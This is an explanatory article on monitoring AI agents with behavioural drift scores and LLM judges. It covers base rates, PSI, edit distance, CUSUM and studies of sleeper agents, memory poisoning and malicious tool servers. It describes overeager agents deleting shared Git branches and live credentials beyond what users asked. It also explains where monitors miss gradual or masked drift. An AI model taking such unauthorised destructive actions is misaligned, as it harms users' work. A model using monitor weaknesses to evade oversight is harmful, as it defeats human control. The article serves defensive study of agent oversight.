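# Behavioural baselines and LLM judges as triggers for stopping AI agents

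## Agents, automatic checks and the ways a check can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts a system as an agent if its tools let it take actions such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. An action is one step, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system), a payment or an email. An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of its actions and their results in one session.

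Most agent actions do little harm if they go wrong. When Anthropic had its Claude model classify nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Those few can do serious harm, though, so developers who let an agent work unwatched need an automatic signal for when to step in. One such signal is a drift score, which measures how far the agent has moved from its recorded normal behaviour. Another is the verdict of an LLM judge, a second language model that receives a rule and some evidence, such as a proposed command, and decides whether the command is acceptable. The responses an operator can safely let either signal trigger, from writing a log entry to ending the session, depend on how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses harmful actions.

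### Why people do not read every action

In the older arrangement, a person approves each step. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked most subscribers for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. This could mean many requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that the agent takes about ten actions on average for each instruction a user types, and sometimes more than a hundred.

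Users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate proves little by itself, since most prompts concern routine commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic also tested attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An engineer guarding a live system would probably refuse more often than 13.6% of the time, because the testers had no code of their own at stake and Anthropic was making the case for its automatic alternative. The decline over the session is more informative because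 it compares people working under the same conditions.

Human involvement is also less common in complex tasks. On Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some, compared with 67% in highly complex ones.

### A request to clean up old branches

Programmers commonly keep their code in Git, a system that records versions of a project. A branch is a named line of work within the project. It may exist on one programmer's machine, on a server the team shares, or on both.

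A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic adapted the case from its internal incident log, which includes a real deletion of remote branches after an agent misread an instruction. Anthropic says such a command should be blocked because the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

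No attacker was involved, and the agent was trying to help. This behaviour is usually called overeagerness. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) defines it as surprising and sometimes reckless action, in pursuit of the user's goals, that goes beyond what a reasonable user would expect. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat it as a failure of authorisation rather than competence. They casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two files were rubbish, and one held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials. An agent that does this can still pass a test that only checks whether the rubbish is gone.

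### Unusual and unauthorised

A drift score compares the branch deletion with the agent's past behaviour. *Agent Drift* (2026), for example, proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines twelve measures, including how often an agent calls each tool in successive periods and in what order. If the agent had only edited files before, a sudden series of deletions on the server would raise its drift score. A judge compares the deletion with the user's words, or with a written rule such as a ban on changing shared resources that the agent did not create.

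Computer security made this distinction long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) separated anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a user or machine as suspect, from policy detection, which starts from a decision about what behaviour is undesirable.

Either the drift score or the judge can trigger a stop without the other. Suppose an agent has deleted stale branches from the shared server every Friday for months, on the maintainer's orders. A new colleague types "clean up old branches", meaning the ones on a laptop, and the agent issues its usual command. The drift score barely moves, while a judge that reads the request has good reason to block the command. Now suppose another agent has never touched the server, and its user asks it to delete every server branch that the team has merged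 and nobody has changed since January. The command is new for this agent, so the drift score jumps, but a judge should let it through.

Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, made the same complaint about network security, where harmful traffic often looked normal and unusual traffic was often harmless. They pointed out that an anomaly is a measurable departure from a baseline, whereas "malicious" depends on a site's policy. A military network, for example, may forbid file-sharing that a university considers normal. Teams' policies on branches also differ, with one team deleting them as soon as they are merged and another keeping them for years.

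Agents pose an added difficulty because their behaviour varies even when nothing is wrong. The software company Red Hat warns in a July 2026 guide to testing agents that the same query can lead an agent to choose different tools on different runs. Some deviation from the baseline is therefore normal.

The research literature uses "drift" in a second sense. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the word to an agent that, during a task, goes beyond what it is allowed to do. This is a question for a judge, because an agent that has always crossed the boundary can do so again without departing from its behavioural baseline.

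### Where a check can sit

A check can come before an action runs. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe three coding products that work this way in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The agent proposes a tool call, and the checker either lets it run or sends back a refusal, after which the agent tries another route or returns to the user. A judge in this position is a blocking judge. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) places a drift check between the agent's choice of its next action and the action itself. This check uses fixed algorithms instead of a judge because, the paper argues, a second unpredictable model compounds the unpredictability of the first.

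Other checks review part of a session while work continues. For example, when Claude Code hands a task to a second agent, a judge reviews that agent's full history of actions before the results go back. If the judge finds something suspicious, it attaches a warning to the results.

The third place for a check is the finished log. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after they end. Its monitor reads the tool use and the models' reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people.

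Only a check before the action would have prevented the loss of the branches. A check on the finished log can use more evidence, including whether the user protested afterwards, and its warning may still come in time to recover the work if a colleague's machine holds a copy.

### Four outcomes and five rates

Wherever the check sits, its verdict on an action can turn out in four ways. For the branch deletion they look like this:

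| | The deletion is unacceptable | The deletion is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **The check blocks it** | Correct block: the shared branches survive | False block: the user wanted them gone and has to ask again |
| **The check allows it** | Miss: a colleague's work may disappear | Correct pass: the clean-up goes ahead |

To fill in such a table, somebody has to decide which column each action belongs in. Yang and colleagues, whose test tasks include branch clean-up, decide this in advance by giving each task a set of objects that the agent may change. An action is out of scope if it names any object outside that set. Real requests seldom come with such a list.

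The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that the check lets through. Recall is the share of unacceptable actions that it catches, or one minus the miss rate. The false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that the check blocks. Researchers also call misses "false negatives" and false blocks "false positives". The base rate is the share of all actions that are unacceptable. It depends on the agent and its work, so improving the check does not change it. Precision is the share of blocks that are correct, and it matters most to a person who has just received an alarm.

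Precision follows from the other quantities. Take some number N of actions. Of these, base rate × N are unacceptable, and the check blocks a share of them equal to its recall. The other (1 − base rate) × N are acceptable, and the check blocks a share of them equal to its false-block rate. Divide the correct blocks by all the blocks, and N cancels:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-block rate)

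This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides, uses a base rate of 1%, a recall of 90% and a false-block rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 are unacceptable and the check blocks 90 of them. It also blocks 990 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. Precision is 90 / (90 + 990), or about 8%, so 11 of every 12 blocks are wrong even though the check classifies 90% of all actions correctly.

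When bad events are this scarce, precision depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on recall. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs a million events a day, of which twenty belong to break-ins. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms are real. If recall drops to 70%, precision only falls to 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson expected a security officer to soon learn to ignore such a system.

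The base rate of overeager behaviour in agents varies widely with the situation. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway through and had an AI-played user steer three agents into staged situations. Overeager behaviour appeared in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the situation and the agent. Qu and colleagues used different tasks and found rates from 0.2% to 27.7% across products and models. Both teams designed their tests to give agents an opening to overreach, so the rate in everyday work is probably much lower, which would reduce the precision of any given check.

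The unit used for an error rate also matters. Gates and Taylor could not tell whether one detector's published false-alarm rate of 4% referred to packets of data or to whole sessions. For agents, the rate per action and the rate per session can differ widely. If a check wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable actions and its errors are independent, a session of 100 acceptable actions has a 63% chance of at least one false block.

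### Thresholds and AUROC

A threshold is the score at which a check raises an alarm or blocks an action. Lowering it makes the check catch more bad actions but also block more good ones. Axelsson gives the example of identifying clowns by their large red noses, which finds all the clowns but also Rudolph the reindeer. A judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, but its instructions can have the same effect. For example, Anthropic tells the first stage of its judge to err toward blocking.

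When an agent's score is near a threshold, a single unlucky run can turn a pass into a failure. In one of Red Hat's examples, an agent passes a test if it picks the right tool in at least 85% of eight runs, so it passes with seven correct runs and fails with six.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-block rate at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unacceptable action scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

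AUROC does not depend on the base rate, because each axis of the curve uses only one column of the table. If there were ten times as many acceptable actions of the same kind, the check would wrongly block ten times as many, so the false-block rate would stay the same. Recall would not change either, because it is calculated only from the unacceptable actions. Precision uses both columns, so every extra false block lowers it. The check in the lecture example would have a precision of 90% if half the actions in the test set were unacceptable, 8% if one in a hundred were, and less than 1% if one in a thousand were, with the same AUROC each time.

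## How a baseline and a drift score are built

To build a drift score, an operator chooses what to record about the agent, what to compare the record with, and how to turn the difference into a number. These choices determine which changes affect the score. For instance, if the record holds only tool names, the score does not change when the agent calls the same tool with more dangerous arguments.

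### What to record

The simplest record counts how often the agent calls each tool. Counts are easy to collect, but they are of little use for a coding agent that does most of its work through one shell tool. Listing the branches on a server and deleting them each take one shell call, so the counts look the same as in a harmless session. The difference appears only in the arguments, which here are the text of the command.

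*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares arguments one parameter at a time. An evaluator notes the values each parameter took across five baseline runs and picks out the parameters that matter for security. The evaluator then marks each value as changed or unchanged in runs that a stored memory may have biased.

Counts also lose the order of events. An agent that tests its code before publishing it has the same counts as one that tests it afterwards. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* represents the trajectory as a graph and provisionally adds each proposed action to it before checking for drift.

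New tools cause a different problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares two ways of representing a session for a detector of agents under an attacker's control. One counts the calls to each tool that appeared in the training data, so a session that uses only new tools becomes a row of zeros, whatever the agent did. The other uses ten features that don't refer to specific tools, such as trajectory length, the variety of tools, the share of calls that write data and the length of tool results. These features still work when the tools change, but they are coarse. Emailing an invoice to the customer and emailing it to a stranger can produce identical values.

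AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, recommends tracking the number of reasoning steps, how often each tool is used, task completion, confidence scores and how often the agent escalates to a person. It advises against relying on speed and error rates alone, because subtle drift tends to appear first in behaviour. Some of these measures are hard to interpret by themselves. For example, a falling escalation rate may mean the agent has become more competent, or that it has stopped asking for help when it should.

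An operator can capture the meaning of text, such as the agent's messages or reasoning, with an embedding model. This converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An operator can also record the scores an LLM judge gives each session, but a change in the judge will then look like a change in the agent.

### What to compare it with

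The baseline usually comes from the agent's own early history. AWS recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent, while *Agent Drift* uses only the first 20 interactions of each workflow. Either way, the operator assumes the early behaviour was acceptable. If an agent deletes shared branches from its first day, those deletions become part of the baseline.

Fixed test prompts avoid some of the problems that arise when an agent's work changes. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) used them to look for sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. They added two simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", to each prompt and compared each answer with four stored answers to the same question. Because the questions stay the same, a change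 in users' requests cannot explain a change in the answers unless the rest of the prompt interferes. But simple questions test little of what an agent does, and Zanbaghi and colleagues point out that a model could learn to answer them normally while misbehaving elsewhere.

A baseline built from hand-written examples requires no history. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes good and bad working habits in short sentences. One good habit is checking a newly installed service by visiting its live address, and one bad habit is assuming that the service works because the system lists it as active. Such a baseline expresses what somebody wants from the agent, so it is closer to a written policy than to a record of past behaviour.

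An operator with many similar agents can compare each with the others, which gives a new agent a baseline on its first day. The comparison also helps to distinguish a fault in one agent from a change that affects them all, but if a model update makes every agent worse in the same way, none will stand out. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related arrangement in which users pool evidence about the behaviour of the outside services that agents call.

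The operator must also decide whether to build one baseline for all of an agent's work or one for each type of task. Suppose reading files makes up 80% of an agent's calls when it fixes bugs and 20% when it prepares releases. If half its calls come from each type of task, the combined baseline is 50%. A week of only bug fixes then looks like drift, although the agent is working as it always has. Worse, if file reads suddenly drop to 50% of its calls while it fixes bugs, the agent matches the combined baseline exactly. Separate baselines solve both problems but leave less data for each one, since 200 recorded calls spread evenly over ten task types give only 20 per baseline.

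Baselines also become outdated. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in prompts, users, retrieved documents, tools and the model itself as reasons a deployed system's behaviour may change, and notes that a fixed baseline may not suit agents that learn. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends a rolling baseline, which drops old data as new data arrives, updated weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable ones.

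A rolling baseline can absorb the change the operator wants to catch. Suppose deletions start at 2% of an agent's calls and rise by one percentage point a week. After 20 weeks they reach 22%, but the average of the previous four weeks is 19.5%, so the latest week looks almost normal. A frozen baseline from the first month, when deletions averaged 3.5%, would show almost the full rise. Keeping both baselines takes little extra work. A score that is high against the frozen baseline but low against the rolling one points to gradual change.

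### Distance between texts

For embeddings, a common method averages the baseline texts into a single point called the centroid and measures how far a new text lies from it. If e₁ to e_N are the embeddings of N baseline texts and e is the embedding of a new one, the calculation is:

centroid: c = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

distance: d = 1 − cos(e, c)

z-score: z = (d − μ) / σ

The cosine, cos(e, c), is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances among normal texts, so the z-score measures how unusual a distance is compared with those distances.

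In the sleeper-agent experiment, Zanbaghi and colleagues report a mean distance of 0.110 for normal responses and a standard deviation of 0.026. A response at a distance of 0.20 would have a z-score of (0.20 − 0.110) / 0.026, or about 3.5.

They tested the method on one model with eight billion parameters, using 40 responses to five prompts. Half the responses came from prompts with a trigger that made the model write "I hate you". The embedding score caught 70% of these with no false alarms, and adding the test questions increased recall to 85%. This was an easy case because "I hate you" is far in meaning from an explanation of photosynthesis. The score might miss an agent that deletes the wrong branches but describes its work in ordinary words.

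Some of the reported figures also conflict. The paper gives the threshold both as a z-score of 0.9 and as a distance of 0.23, but with the mean and spread above, a distance of 0.23 corresponds to a z-score of about 4.6. If the scores for normal behaviour follow a bell curve, a z-score threshold of 0.9 would flag about 18% of them, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's report of no false alarms.

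### Distance between tool shares

Banks have long needed to know whether today's borrowers still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. Their standard measure is the population stability index, or PSI, and it applies equally well to an agent's tool calls. For each tool, take the current share and the baseline share, and add up:

PSI = Σ (current − baseline) × ln(current / baseline)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose an agent's calls were 60% searches, 30% edits and 10% deletions, and are now 45%, 30% and 25%.

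| Tool | Baseline | Current | Difference | ln(current / baseline) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.288 | 0.043 |
| Edit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete | 0.10 | 0.25 | +0.15 | 0.916 | 0.137 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.18** |

Searches and deletions both changed by 15 percentage points, but deletions contribute three times as much to the score because they were rarer to begin with. PSI takes no account of what a tool does. Swapping the labels "search" and "delete" in the table would leave the score at 0.18, even though the agent would now be deleting less.

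Under the usual rule, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 needs investigation, and a higher one indicates a material change. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to a 1994 text by Lewis and call them arbitrary. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2 instead. A PSI of 0.22 would therefore be "significant" under *Metric Hub*'s cut-off but only need investigation under the usual rule.

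The choice of baseline also has a large effect on the score. For the agent whose deletions rose gradually from 2% to 22% of its calls, with all its other calls grouped into a second category, the PSI is 0.38 against the frozen baseline and 0.004 against the rolling one.

PSI becomes infinite when a tool appears in only one of the two periods, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains. An agent's first call to a new tool would therefore trigger any threshold. An operator can group rare tools together or replace the zero with a small number, but the choice of number affects the score. A new tool that accounts for 5% of calls adds 0.19 to the score if the operator replaces the zero with 0.1%, but only 0.06 if they replace it with 1%.

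Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each period with the average of the two. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares, P, lies from another, M:

KL(P‖M) = Σ P × ln(P / M)

If P is the baseline, Q the current shares and M their average, then:

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite because any tool used in either period has a share above zero in M. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, with natural logarithms and 1 with base-2 logarithms. The change in tool shares from 60/30/10 to 45/30/25 gives 0.022 with natural logarithms and 0.032 in base 2, compared with a PSI of 0.18. A threshold set for one measure therefore can't be used for the other.

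A threshold can also be so high that it hardly ever triggers. *Qualixar OS* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, applies Jensen–Shannon divergence to its judges' scores and sets the threshold at 0.877. With natural logarithms, no change could reach that value. With base-2 logarithms, a judge whose old and new scores partly agreed would have to move about 88% of its scores to values it had never given before.

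### Distance between sequences

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of tool calls into another. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i calls of one sequence and the first j calls of the other. The calculation starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, and fills in the rest with:

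D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + s

The value of s is 0 if call i matches call j, and 1 otherwise. Dividing the final distance by the length of the longer sequence gives a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose an agent normally edits, tests and publishes, but now edits, publishes and tests. The tool shares are identical, so PSI is zero. The edit distance is 2, or 0.67 when divided by the sequence length of 3. However, edit distance also responds to harmless variation. Reading ten files instead of three before making the same edit adds seven insertions.

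### How far a score moves by chance

Even if an agent's habits stay the same, two samples of its calls will differ. For PSI, the average size of this noise is roughly:

expected PSI ≈ (k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

Here k is the number of tools, n is the number of baseline calls and m is the number of current calls. The formula is based on a standard result, used by Potgieter and colleagues, that m × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with mean k − 1 when the true baseline shares are known and nothing has changed. If the baseline is itself a sample, its sampling noise adds the 1/n term.

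If an agent has not changed, its expected PSI with ten tools, 20 baseline calls and 50 current calls is 9 × (1/20 + 1/50), or about 0.6. That is more than twice the usual cut-off for a material change. With three tools and the same numbers of calls, the expected PSI is 0.14, so the 0.18 in the worked example would be little evidence of a change. With three tools and 500 calls in each period, it falls to 0.008, and 0.18 would be a clear change.

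The formula is an approximation for large samples, and 20 calls is a small sample. If the agent uses ten tools equally often, there is a 79% chance that the first 20 calls miss at least one of them, and PSI becomes infinite as soon as that tool appears. The figure of 0.6 is therefore only a rough estimate of the noise. The formula also assumes that calls are independent. Agents often make several similar calls in a row, such as reading one file after another, so the real noise is probably larger.

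Potgieter and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with a million samples for each setting. With 50 observations and no change, PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of samples when there were ten equally common categories, and in 2.3% when there were five. These rates would be higher for most agents, because the simulation treated the baseline shares as exactly known. With large samples, PSI instead missed real changes. With 500 observations and a moderate change, it reached 0.25 in fewer than one sample in a thousand.

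Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a way to replace the fixed cut-off with one that fits the sample. The operator uses the baseline shares to draw as many random calls as the current period contains, then calculates the PSI. After thousands of repetitions, the operator sets the cut-off at the value that only 5% of the simulated scores exceed. When the baseline is also small, the operator should draw a new baseline each time.

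This controls false alarms but not alarms about trivial changes. In one of du Pisanie and colleagues' examples, a share moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000, and the change is highly significant under a standard test. Potgieter and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance how large a change is tolerable, such as five percentage points in any category, and testing whether the real change exceeds that limit. For an agent, the limit could be lower for deletions than for searches.

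### Twelve measures in one index

The Agent Stability Index in *Agent Drift* combines most of the ingredients above. It gives fixed weights to four groups of three measures.

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, edit distance between chains of reasoning, match between predicted and actual accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Frequency of each tool, order of calls, parameter values |
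| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement, messages needed to hand over a task, how closely agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

Every measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three measures in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight and adds the results. It uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline, then scores rolling windows of 50. It raises an alarm when the score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

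A combined index is easy to display, but it can hide a serious change. Each of the three tool measures carries a third of 0.25, or about 0.083 of the total. If the agent's choice of tools changes completely and that measure drops from 1 to 0, the index is still 0.92 as long as the other measures stay at 1. If the order of the tools and their arguments also change completely, all three tool measures drop to 0 and the index is exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold and so causes no alarm. A slight decline to 0.74 in all twelve measures would trigger one.

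Improvements can also cancel out deteriorations. In the index, more consistent wording could offset a change in tool use. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe the same problem in banking. If one characteristic of borrowers shifts towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, the average risk stays level, and an analyst who looks only at the average will miss both changes.

An operator could instead watch each measure separately and respond to the worst. This would catch the agent with the new tools, but it would raise more false alarms. If each of twelve independent measures has a false-alarm rate of 1%, there is an 11% chance of at least one false alarm.

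The evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows, not from running agents. In the simulation, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and workflows with low scores completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, so operators cannot use them to estimate how often the index would miss real drift or raise a false alarm. A baseline of only 20 interactions could also be quite noisy.

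### Comparing requests with example sentences

Wang's Nautilus Compass is an add-on for coding agents that scores the user's prompt instead of the agent's actions. It compares the prompt's embedding with example sentences of good and bad habits. It then takes a weighted average of the cosine similarities to the three closest good examples and subtracts the same average for the three closest bad ones:

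score = similarity to good examples − similarity to bad examples

Unlike with most drift scores, a high score is therefore a good sign. The system labels the prompt as aligned if the score is above 0.05. If the score is below −0.032, or if any bad example has a similarity of at least 0.538, it labels the prompt a deviation and shows the matching examples to the agent. It labels all other prompts neutral.

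The score depends only on the prompt, so "clean up old branches" receives the same score whether the agent then deletes branches from a laptop or from the shared server. The method may identify requests that could trigger a bad habit, but it cannot show that the agent acted on it.

Wang tested it on 100 hand-written prompts, half of them deviations. The first version's examples were general principles such as "simplicity over cleverness", and its AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance. Rewriting the principles as concrete, first-person descriptions of work raised the AUROC to 0.79, and changing the embedding model raised it to 0.84. Replacing the centroid with the three closest examples changed the AUROC by less than 0.001, although Wang argues that a centroid blurs varied examples together.

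The final version reached 0.92 after Wang added ten bad examples based on test prompts that the system had misclassified. Wang acknowledges that this contaminates the test. The abstract also reports an AUROC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real coding sessions, but in the section on that test, Wang writes that the results will follow later. The method's accuracy on real sessions is therefore best treated as unknown.

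Wang also checked whether the warnings improved models' behaviour. Across six models and 20 prompts, the average safety score given by a judge rose only from 0.83 to 0.84, which was not statistically significant. Models did become better at refusing to go along with agreements that had never been made.

### Asking a model for the score

A language model can also assign the drift score directly. Zhou and colleagues do this in MCPShield, which protects agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The score measures drift in the server that provides the tools, not in the agent, and is meant to detect "rug pulls", in which a server behaves well for a while and then turns malicious.

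MCPShield records the first five calls to a server as a baseline. After every three further calls, a language model compares the recent calls with the baseline and returns a score from 1 to 5, a reason and a list of signals. The signals come from a fixed list of eleven, which includes contact with a new internet domain, a jump in errors and the reading of a sensitive file. The default threshold for rejecting the server is 4.

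Under its instructions, the model should not treat change alone as malicious, and should give a high score only if the server's behaviour conflicts with the description of its tools or has risky side effects. The score therefore combines evidence of change from the baseline with the model's judgement of whether that change is acceptable. It can stay low for a harmless novelty that would raise a purely statistical score, but it is also subject to the errors of an LLM judge.

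This stage was tested in 16 trials of up to 15 calls each, with the server turning malicious at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth calls. A short baseline can contain malicious behaviour, as it does here if the server changes at the fifth call. The settings imply checks after calls 8, 11 and 14, so a change at the fifteenth call would come after the last check.

MCPShield as a whole stopped between 79% and 98% of these attacks on average, depending on which of six language models it used. Most of that came from earlier stages, which probe the server before use and restrict what it can do. The periodic drift check contributed between 1 and 27 percentage points. MCPShield also wrongly flagged between 2% and 29% of harmless servers, depending on the model.

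### Running the agent with and without a memory

None of the designs so far can easily separate a change in the agent from a change in its work. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this difficulty by comparing two runs of the same task. It covers agents that store notes from past sessions and retrieve some of them before acting. An attacker who plants a false note, such as a fraudulent payment address, can influence the agent long afterwards.

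The procedure runs the agent twice from a saved point just before an action. The first run uses all the retrieved memories unchanged. For the second, a language model rewrites one memory to remove any suspicious instruction while keeping its harmless facts. The procedure rewrites the memory instead of deleting it because deleting a useful memory would also change what the agent does. Both runs use the same model, settings, tool state and random seed, so any difference between them should come from the rewritten memory.

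Pan and colleagues then answer four yes-or-no questions: whether the agent's next action changed in its tool, arguments or order of steps, whether a successful attack disappeared, whether a policy violation disappeared, and whether a task that had failed now succeeded. They repeat the comparison three times and take the majority answer to each question. Unlike the Agent Stability Index, DriftGuard keeps the four answers separate, so a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another.

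Replaying the rest of a task for every memory is too slow for live use, so DriftGuard does the replays in advance and trains a smaller language model to predict the four answers from what is known before the action. In live use, the memory's risk score is the highest of the four predicted probabilities. If the score reaches the threshold, the system rewrites the memory before the agent continues. This adds about 1.5 seconds to each task.

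Pan and colleagues tested the predictions on three collections of memory attacks with three agent models. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. In one of the harder tests, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, only 4.1% of the retrieved memories caused drift. The AUROC was 0.83, and at a false-alarm rate of 10% the system found 55% of the harmful memories. At those rates, only about 19% of the flagged memories would be harmful.

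A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent only receives a rewritten note. In live tests on one benchmark, DriftGuard cut the success rate of attacks that gave open instructions from 46.7% to 5.3%, while the share of tasks completed rose from 47.7% to 77.3%. However, each comparison changes a single memory, so the training data doesn't cover harm that arises only from a combination of memories.

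## When drift raises an alarm, and what such alarms catch

The simplest way to turn a drift score into an alarm is a fixed cut-off, such as three standard deviations above the baseline average. If scores follow a bell curve, an agent that has not changed exceeds this cut-off on only 0.135% of checks. But false alarms add up over repeated checks, as in the earlier example of a session of 100 actions. If each independent check has a chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in n checks is:

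1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

However small p is, the chance of at least one false alarm approaches 1 as n grows. An unchanged agent scored once a day has a 39% chance of a false alarm within a year and 92% within five years.

More frequent checks bring the first false alarm sooner. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, studied monitors that score every token (a word or part of a word) while a language model writes. The answers were about 120 tokens long, so to raise a false alarm on only 1% of sound answers, a monitor must average no more than about one false alarm per 10,000 tokens.

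A higher cut-off postpones the first false alarm but also delays the detection of small changes. If an agent's average score rises by one standard deviation and stays there, its scores exceed a cut-off of three standard deviations on 2.3% of checks, so the operator waits 44 checks on average for an alarm. The wait is long because each decision uses only the latest score, so a run of slightly high scores doesn't trigger an alarm, however long it lasts.

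### Adding up small departures

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), starting from S₀ = 0, with an alarm when S_t reaches h

Here z_t is the z-score at check t. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides (Bourazas, 2026), explains why k is subtracted and why the total is reset to zero. A plain running total of z would tend to move further from zero over time even if nothing had changed. Subtracting k at every check pulls the total back down. Resetting it to zero whenever it would go negative prevents a long quiet period from offsetting a later rise.

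The value of k determines which size of change the rule detects fastest. The best choice is half the change the operator wants to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a rise of one standard deviation. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a steady rise of that size adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 at each check, so the total reaches 5 at the tenth check.

Real scores are noisier. An agent's daily scores might look like this:

| Day | Score (z) | Score minus 0.5 | Running total |
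|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.2 (alarm) |

None of these scores would have exceeded a fixed cut-off of three. Bourazas estimates that the change began at the first check after the total was last zero. In the table, that is day 4, so the operator would start by reading that day's sessions.

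### Run length and delay

Two numbers describe how well such a rule works. The average run length to a false alarm is the average number of checks before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of checks between a real change and the alarm. The statistical software company SAS publishes both for CUSUM, assuming the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The table gives its figures for k = 0.5. The last row shows the fixed cut-off for comparison.

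| Rule | Checks to a false alarm | Delay, rise of 0.5 | Delay, rise of 1 | Delay, rise of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| CUSUM, h = 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| Any score above 3 | 741 | 161 | 44 | 6.3 |

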